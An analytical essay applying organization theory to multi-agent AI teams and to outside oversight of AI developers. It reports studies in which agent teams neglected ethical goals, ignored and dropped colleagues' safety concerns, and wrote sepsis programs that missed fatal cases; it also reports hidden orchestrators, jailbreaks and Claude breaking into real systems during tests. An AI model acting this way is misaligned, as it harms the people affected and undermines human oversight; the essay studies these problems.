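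In the simplest team, independent agents worked in parallel, and another program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, three agents debated until they reached a consensus. In the third, an orchestrator divided the task among three agents and checked their results. The last kept the orchestrator's control but also let the agents message each other directly. Kim and colleagues call it "hybrid", in a sense unrelated to hybrid organizations.

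| Architecture | Nearest form of organization | Average success | Success in finance | Success in planning | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Merged firm | 47% | 35% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | No coordination | 37% | 55% | 17% | 17.2 |
| Debating agents | Trust | 48% | 61% | 33% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | Leading firm | 46% | 63% | 28% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages | Leading firm, with some trust | 45% | 60% | 35% | 5.1 |

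The error amplification figures in the last column are weaker evidence for a central authority than they appear. They are 17.2 without coordination and 4.4 under an orchestrator, but they are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the record of each team's work, and not counts of failed tasks. Independent agents failed at 63% of their tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

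An orchestrator limited the spread of errors, as Ménard would expect of a central authority, but teams with one were no more successful on average than teams that used debate. Results varied widely between tasks. Compared with a single agent, the best team in finance improved success by 80.8%, and the worst team in planning reduced it by 70.0%.

In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. Independent agents, working without coordination, improved on the single agent by 57%, which is about 70% of the orchestrated team's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing the work rather than from the orchestrator.

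On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues also paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator. For all three companies, the team did better when the weak model led and the strong one did the work. With Anthropic's models, for example, the success rate was 42% with the weak model leading and 37% with the strong one leading. An orchestrator may therefore need position more than skill, to use Ménard's two sources of leadership, but gaps of two to five percentage points on about 100 tasks could easily be due to chance.

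### Why planning tasks favour a single agent

The planning tasks take place in the video game Minecraft, where an agent has to make an object from a given stock of materials. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the stock of materials to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The messages among them took up computation that the agents could have used for planning.

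Each step of such a task changes the materials left for the next, so the steps depend heavily on each other. Orchestrated teams succeeded less often than debating ones, and a single agent did far better than either. This conflicts with a simple reading of Ménard's rule, which would recommend a strong centre when steps are so dependent. Williamson's original diagram, in which highly dependent partners merge, fits the result better. A single agent resembles a merged firm because it has all the information and needs nobody's consent.

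Merging also costs less for agents than for companies, because an agent has no profit incentive that a merger could weaken. If the merged firm's fixed cost in the earlier example were 4 instead of 12, merging would be the cheapest choice whenever dependence times uncertainty exceeded 2.2. Below that level the partners would use trust, so the three stronger hybrid forms would never be cheapest. Much of Ménard's ranking may therefore be unnecessary for AI agents with one owner.

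A single agent can handle only so much work and information. Larger teams can handle more, but Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns a team takes. Their most reliable finding is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, since there are fewer failures left to prevent.

The planning result comes from one set of tasks, and a team with a bigger budget might do better. Dependence between steps also differs from mutual dependence in Ménard's sense, so the result supports integration where work is hard to divide, whether or not anyone has specific assets at stake.

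### A manager that can only criticize

An orchestrator usually divides work, passes on information and judges results, so comparing whole architectures cannot show which of these powers matters. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolates the power to make another agent revise its work.

The teams wrote business reports about gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. For each of 43 laptops, one team's manager could demand up to two revisions, and another team's manager could only comment. The two teams used the same models in the same roles, with the same data and tools.

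Existing theories made opposite predictions about the clarity of the reports. Organization theory suggests that a manager's demands force people to take clearer positions, while other research suggests that language models tend to give in to criticism from an apparent authority (sycophancy) and write vaguely.

The second prediction was closer. Five AI judges gave the teams without forced revision higher scores for both clarity and usefulness. The difference was small, with usefulness averaging 4.72 against 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, though all five judges favored the teams without forced revision. The teams with the more powerful manager also used 51.5% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

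Having a manager made the reports worse only through the revisions it demanded. Before any revision, the two teams' reports were statistically indistinguishable in length, vocabulary and caution. When the manager demanded changes, the typical writer kept 88% of the draft and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the report was no worse than the other team's.

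It is uncertain whether people would notice the harm. The AI judges often disagreed about how good a report was. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the one without forced revision in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would give. The count of cautious words does not depend on anyone's judgment of quality, but caution can be an improvement if the first draft claimed too much.

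Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority is worth having if the manager can verify the work, and harmful if the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The laptops' specifications were easy to check, but 85 of the 86 reports already had them all right, so the managers had almost nothing to correct. The strategic advice needed judgement, and no test could show the managers whether a revision had improved it.

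Better evidence for the first half comes from questions with short, checkable answers. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a flat team with one organized like a company. In the company, executive agents planned the work and chose the workers, a second layer drafted and reviewed an answer, and a third checked the final version. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, GPT-5 mini scored 63 out of 100 in the company and 29 in the flat team. On questions that require combining several facts, it scored 69 in the company and 50 in the flat team.

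The company also used between 46% and 79% fewer tokens. But on puzzles about long stories, it did slightly better with one of three models and worse with the other two. Its executives could also assign a question to a single worker, so some of its advantage may come from using fewer agents. The experiment shows that hierarchy can work well when answers can be checked, but unlike the experiment by Agachan and colleagues, it does not isolate the effect of the power to reject work.

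### Teams that neglect safety

A team of AI agents can perform better than a single agent and still cause more harm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting projects based on cases that US regulators had brought. In one, the agents had to suggest ways to raise a regional bank's profits, and the lender in the actual case had done this through discriminatory loans. The other two tasks were software projects.

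With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, consulting teams scored 0.55 higher for business and 0.48 lower for ethics. Single agents refused more projects, which raised their ethical scores, but 78% of the difference remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters, who read 74 of the proposals, also judged the teams' work less ethical.

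The transcripts suggest two reasons. An agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. When other agents did raise ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later emails.

Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting teams of three to 16 agents. Some were flat, some had several levels, and some worked through a central agent. Structure had little effect on the ethical scores, and teams with a hierarchy or a central agent scored slightly lower on both goals. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger centre is enough to make a team safe.

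*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined what a central authority would need. In the main experiment, a manager divided a programming project among eight coders. The program had to select intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

The team's instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The program's decisions therefore showed which goal its builders had favoured.

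With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less with the two weakest models. A second project was a news recommender whose most popular articles were mostly false. On that project, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

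The manager planned and assigned the work, so these teams already had a central authority. Letting the manager review and reject each coder's work did not reliably close the gap. Nor did review by other coders, instructions to look for safety problems during review, or a rule that coders had to report concerns to the manager. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close it either.

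Two changes worked well together. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program before dividing the work and made one coder the safety lead. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. The table shows the average gain in safety over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
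|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination did at least as well as a single agent on the sepsis program and closed about two thirds of the average gap on the recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. These three actions statistically account for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on sepsis, but only 16% on the recommender, a share that could be due to chance. The researchers did not control which agents tested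 or fixed anything, so even the higher figure does not prove that diffusion of responsibility was the cause.

The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. It did not lead to more testing.

The successful team resembles the French millers more than an ordinary leading firm, because the millers also have a written standard and a body that can enforce it inside each member's mill. Central authority helped the team when it covered one matter, safety, and extended to everyone's work. A ranking by overall strength would not distinguish this authority from the manager's power to review, which was also central but helped much less.

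### Hidden leaders

Members of a human hybrid organization usually know who leads them, but the designer of an AI team can hide the orchestrator from the other agents. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared teams with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. Each of the 365 runs used five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

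In one part, the agents played people in a shared home, and an automated system made increasingly abusive demands on them. In the other, the agents reviewed a software plan that usually contained three planted errors. The agents could speak publicly or write private notes.

Fukui measured what he called "dissociation" by putting three measures on a common scale, then adding the share of private notes to the frequency of protective words and subtracting the frequency of sexual words. When the agents had detailed ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader. Teams with a visible leader and teams with no leader did not differ significantly.

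The index counts words and messages, so it is poor evidence about anything like a mental state. The hidden orchestrator made 44% of its contributions in private, compared with 11% for its workers, but it had been told that the others did not know it existed. It may have spoken less in public simply to follow its instructions.

The type of leader made no difference to performance. By a count of keywords, every team that reviewed a faulty plan found at least one error. But all 60 reviews of a plan without planted errors also contained at least one keyword, so the method may have been too lenient to detect a difference. The experiment gives little reason to prefer a visible leader for better results. A hidden leader might still be harder for human supervisors to monitor, but Fukui did not test this.

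A team of agents without an official leader may still have an unofficial one. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a study of how agents respond to one another's judgements, found that the first reviewer on a list had much more influence than the rest, and that reversing the order alone recovered up to 24 percentage points of accuracy. Designers who want agents to have equal influence therefore need to check the order in which opinions appear as well as the agents' formal powers.

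### Other models and newer ones

Results from one model do not reliably carry over to the next. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks. In the recommender task, teams and single agents became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same.

Srinivasan and colleagues then found gaps of 35 points or more on sepsis with three later models, so the earlier sepsis result may not mean that better training was solving the problem. Unlike Shen's coders, theirs did not normally approve each other's work. The two experiments therefore do not show that newer models are less safe in teams, but they do show that a company has to test its own team, because a good result with another model or arrangement may not carry over.

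The safety experiments also rely heavily on one company's models. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Anthropic's. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, but one of those models scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The other often failed to send emails in the required format, so its teams performed badly for reasons unrelated to authority.

Kim and colleagues checked their results on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using only the web research tasks. The best team for each model used either an orchestrator or debate, as in the main experiment. Independent agents did better than a single agent with both Gemini models, whereas they had done worse on these tasks before.

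The formula that Kim and colleagues had developed to choose an architecture also did poorly in the check. In the main experiment, it picked the best architecture in 87% of the cases held back for testing. For the three newer models, it always recommended the orchestrator with direct messages, which was never the best choice. The formula may be useful for models and tasks like those used to develop it, but not yet as a general guide to organizing agents.

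### What a central authority needs

Together, the experiments suggest that central authority helps only if its holder can verify the work and knows the overall goal. No experiment has varied these two conditions separately while keeping everything else the same. The evidence comes from comparing different tasks and teams, and it supports a narrower version of the claim.

A central authority needs to be able to verify work mainly when it has the power to reject it. It can usefully coordinate work without that ability, as when an orchestrator prevents two agents from doing the same job without knowing whether either does it well. In the laptop experiment, managers directed the order of work in both teams, and the harm came from the extra power to demand revisions.

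An invented example shows how the value of that power depends on verification. Suppose a manager reviews 100 pieces of work at a cost of 0.5 each. Fixing an error is worth 10, and revising good work does harm worth 2. The net value of the reviews is then

10 × errors fixed − 2 × good pieces revised − 50.

| Manager | Faulty pieces | Errors fixed | Good pieces revised | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
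| Can test the work | 20 | 16 | 4 | 102 |
| Can only give an opinion | 20 | 2 | 40 | −110 |
| Can test the work, but it is mostly good | 5 | 4 | 5 | −20 |

The first two rows match the contrast between checkable answers and open-ended reports. The third shows that when errors are rare, the overhead of a manager can outweigh its benefit, even if the manager has a good test. This may be one reason extra agents stop helping once a single agent is reliable enough.

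Knowing the overall goal is not enough either. The manager in the sepsis experiment knew both goals and could run the program, but its reviews did not make the team safe. It approved the parts one at a time, and a program can miss sepsis cases even if each part does what its coder intended. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could repair any part of it. It therefore seems that authority over safety must also cover the combined result, and that a particular agent must have the duty to use it.

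The company with four payment agents could apply this by having one of them test complete payments, from invoice to transfer, with the power to stop any that fail. Checking each agent's step separately might miss a payment in which every step follows its own rule but the money goes to a fraudster.

The safety lead in the experiment was itself an AI agent, so the team became safer but no person gained more control. A company could put an employee in that role instead, but the employee would need the same power to test and change the whole result, and enough time to use it. None of these experiments shows how well a person would do the job.

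## Where present oversight arrangements between AI organizations fall on the ranking

Separate organizations also divide decisions about AI among themselves. Ménard's ranking applies to them directly, because they own assets, bargain over gains and can usually leave the arrangement. A developer sets rules for the companies that build on its model. Six developers exchange information about dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after technical standards for AI agents, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviews Anthropic's risk assessments. The ranking is harder to apply to US government access to models before release, because a government also has authority that the developers did not create.

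No published work appears to place these arrangements on the ranking, so the last column of the table is an inference from Ménard's criteria and what the organizations have disclosed.

| Arrangement | What the parties share | Who can bind whom | Cost of a breach | Can a party leave? | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage rules | Usually only access to the model | The developer binds the builder | Loss of access | Yes, after testing another model | Leading firm, or a market |
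| Frontier Model Forum | Information about flaws and threats | Apparently nobody | Not public | Yes | Information-based network |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Standards and software | The board decides on shared projects | Loss of compatibility | Yes, with a copy of the software | Formal body with narrow powers |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic's internal information | Anthropic can redact; METR cannot stop a release | Public criticism | Yes, on both sides | Trust, backed by a contract |
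| Voluntary US pre-release access | Early access to models | Neither side | Not public | Yes, while access is voluntary | Trust |

### Rules for companies that build on a model

The software firm behind the earlier payments service runs it on a model developed by another company. The developer's terms limit how the firm may use the model, and the developer can cut off its access for breaking them. If the firm pays a standard fee and the two companies pool no resources, Ménard would call this a market. But the service cannot run without the model, so the developer directs the firm much as a leading firm would.

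The harder it is for the firm to switch, the more power this gives the developer. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that an open technical connection does not make a builder economically independent. If a builder designs its product around the way one orchestrator finds, ranks and tests outside services, that investment is worth less with another orchestrator, so the orchestrator's owner can demand more of the gains. If moving to another model would cost the payments firm 30, the developer can raise its fees or tighten its rules until the firm is almost 30 worse off without giving it a reason to leave.

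Hydari and Muzaffar add that builders are better protected if customers also need them to take responsibility for the result. A general-purpose agent may soon read invoices as well as a specialist product does, but replacing an auditor also requires someone to take responsibility for the accounts.

From the builder's side, the centre can look too strong, since one party writes the rules, interprets them and punishes breaches. It would help if builders could appeal to an independent body and kept a second model ready. The centre looks too weak against customers who never meant to stay, because losing access hardly deters them once they have what they wanted. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to the US Congress, describes "adversarial distillation", in which a company breaks a developer's terms by training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copy gains the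 stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

To measure both problems, a developer could pay testers to break its rules and count how many it catches, then check how many honest builders it suspends by mistake and how long they wait to regain access.

### Sharing warnings in the Frontier Model Forum

Developers can make distillation harder by warning each other. The article *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing detection methods and information about violations of their terms in April 2026. The Maghribi traders also relied on news of cheating, but they then refused to hire anyone who had cheated. If the developers jointly refused to serve a customer, they could face the same antitrust problem as the diamond dealers.

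The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023, and its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it has an executive director, a board of members' representatives and funding from members' fees. In March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed an agreement to share information voluntarily about flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum planned to try sharing with other developers.

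The Frontier Model Forum fits the information-based networks in Ménard's 2021 map, whose members share information but keep their key assets. No public document shows that the Forum's board can make a member disclose a flaw or delay a release, so having its own board and staff is not enough to place it near the top of the ranking. The full agreement is not public, according to a comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any penalty.

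Voluntary sharing invites free riding. Suppose each of the six members finds one serious flaw a year. A member that reports its flaw loses 3, because rivals learn where its model is weak, and each of the other five gains 1. If everyone reports, each member gains 5 and loses 3, so any one member would be 3 better off staying silent. Even if the others punish silence by withholding a year's information, a member still gains by staying silent unless they detect it more than three times in five, and they can rarely know what a member has found.

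A stronger centre could inspect members' records, but members who had to disclose every flaw might search less thoroughly or write less down. Members can also run their businesses without the Forum, so they depend little on one another. The matching rule therefore suggests that a loose network is about right. Meserole, who runs the Forum, thinks building on trusted relationships will be faster than creating new institutions. He also asks the government to clarify what developers may share under antitrust and export control law.

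The best evidence of whether the Forum is too weak would be the dates when a flaw was discovered and when other members learned of it. The Forum is too weak if members often learn of a flaw months after a rival discovered it and could have prevented harm by knowing sooner. If the delays are short, or earlier warnings would not have prevented harm, inspectors would add cost for little benefit.

### A planned standards authority

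Three of the Forum's members want a body that does more than the Forum. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Without inspection and penalties, it would have much less authority over its members than the French millers' governing body has.

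Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI developer, by contrast, could refuse to join the authority, or leave it when a standard became inconvenient. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that this plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The authority is not expected to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first, but some people in the industry fear it will become a barrier to new competitors.

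Competition law is a further obstacle. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit that accuses the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A shared safety test is probably easier to defend than an agreed pace of development, because companies can still compete to pass the test first.

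Whether the developers need such a body depends partly on whether they share a reputation. If an accident at one company makes customers distrust them all, the developers resemble millers with a common brand, and under the matching rule a stronger centre than the Forum would suit them better. If customers move to a rival instead, the developers' reputations are separate, and each has less reason to accept another's inspectors. Sales figures after past incidents would help show how customers respond.

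Developers have also made public promises that no body enforces. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the call has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### Shared standards for agents

The Agentic AI Foundation has a formal governing body that needs few powers to punish. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, set up the foundation in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The other founding projects were goose, an agent program, and AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents. By May 2026 the foundation had 190 member organizations (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation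 Adds 43 New Members*, 2026).

Power is less widely spread than membership. The Agentic AI Foundation says its eight founding "platinum" members each have a representative on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Under the foundation's membership terms, platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, but the tier is listed as unavailable. Each project has its own rules for making changes.

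The board can decide which projects to accept, but it does not run its members' businesses. It does not need a private court because members gain little by ignoring a common protocol. Suppose a company would gain 20 from using its own protocol but lose 1 for each partner it could no longer connect to. With more than 20 such partners, it will keep to the shared protocol without any inspector. But a company so large that its partners would follow it to a new protocol would not lose those connections, so it could act as a leading firm whatever the voting rules are.

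The foundation therefore seems strong enough for compatibility, but that is less certain for security. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that agents can make decisions too fast for people to oversee in real time, and that a crisis among agents could spread to the wider economy. They add that no single actor controls how well the agents' economy is separated from the wider one. A careless company's agents can therefore harm a careful company, so companies depend on each other more than their contracts suggest.

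The foundation could respond by certifying products that pass a security test, but the companies with guaranteed board seats might write the test to suit their own products. The foundation would do well to check first how quickly members install security fixes. Certification would be justified if many members leave known holes open for months, but if most install fixes within days, they don't need a stronger central authority.

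### Outside review

METR's agreement with Anthropic became less restrictive in late 2026, but METR still cannot make Anthropic do anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

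Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

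METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much the remaining power matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had announced. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but cannot check much of its reasoning.

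By Ménard's criteria, this arrangement is closer to trust than to coordination by a third party. The bodies that certify European food can refuse a label, but METR can only publish criticism or stop working with Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, METR is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors do not need the bank's permission.

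Review can have effects even when the reviewer has no authority. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR at the time expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

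A loose arrangement between Anthropic and METR is reasonable if judged only by how much they need each other, since Anthropic also works with other evaluators and METR has reviewed other developers. But their uncertainty is high, and people outside both organizations could bear most of the harm from a mistake. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic alone decides what to do about such a disagreement.

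Giving METR a veto over releases would settle disagreements, but not necessarily well. Much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The laptop experiment suggests that giving someone the power to reject work can do harm if they cannot verify it. A reviewer with a veto would also share responsibility for each release, and might later have to judge its own decision.

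A more modest change would guarantee reviewers access and require developers to answer their objections before a release. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California's November 2026 proposals include independent monitors inside AI laboratories. If the law guaranteed the monitors' access, a developer could not end an awkward review by withdrawing permission.

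To find out whether reviewers need more access or more authority, someone could plant known problems in the material they receive. If the reviewers miss most of the problems, they need more time, staff or information, and a veto would not help. If they find the problems but the developer releases the model without fixing them, the reviewers need more authority.

### Authority that the parties did not create

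Some developers voluntarily give the US government early access to their models. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that many developers already had voluntary channels with the government, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He cited a May report of a deal to review models for national security before release. Each channel links one developer with the government, and neither side can bind the other, so this access comes closest to trust in the ranking.

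The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal exchanges in which a developer briefs an agency on a new threat or the first results of its own tests. A loose arrangement has advantages for these exchanges, because developers might volunteer less if a briefing could lead to a penalty.

A government can also impose its authority by law, which a developer cannot decline as it could a voluntary agreement. Hashim and colleagues report that California's proposals include emergency shutdowns as well as monitors. A developer would find a request for early access harder to refuse from a government that could order a shutdown. It would keep its model and its profits, but in effect share with the government the decision on when to release.

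A government power to order shutdowns does not fit well in Ménard's category of outside regulators, such as the European Commission in the Galileo project. A cheesemaker who dislikes the rules of a certified label can give up the label and still sell cheese, but a developer under a shutdown order would have no comparable way out. Under Ménard's distinction between authority and hierarchy, such an order is closer to hierarchy, because the companies that have to obey it neither created the power nor share control of it. But the arrangement is not a firm, because the government does not own or manage the developers. Williamson's idea of law as part of the firms' environment fits the threat of a shutdown well, but not a government office that takes part in decisions about particular models.

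An outside authority can correct choices that suit the parties but endanger others. The matching rule cannot justify such an authority, because it counts only the parties' own costs. Suppose an accident would cost developers 10 and everyone else 90. A strict outside check would cost developers 2 and cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. This would reduce the developers' expected losses by only 0.5, less than the check costs them, so they will not choose it. But it would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by 5.

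A mistaken shutdown order can harm users as well as the developer. Meserole argues that one of the best responses to AI-enabled cyberattacks is to give defenders advanced capabilities first. Withdrawing a model may leave hospitals and water companies without a tool for finding their own weaknesses, while attackers use a different model. Developers would also have no vote on a shutdown order, unlike the millers, who can vote on their board's rules.

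Voluntary access therefore looks too weak for routine checks if developers can choose what to show, and a shutdown would be too drastic a response to most doubts about a model. Intermediate powers would suit uncertain evidence better. For example, the government could require a further test, or limit a model to approved users while the test runs. It would also need the staff to run such tests. 李 reports that some people planning the developers' standards authority think the Center may lack the resources for increasingly complex testing.

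Officials could show whether they need stronger powers by publishing how many serious problems they found before each release, how many of these the developer had missed, and how many it then fixed. Voluntary access may be enough if developers usually fix the problems officials point out, but the case for binding powers is much stronger if they often release models without fixing them.
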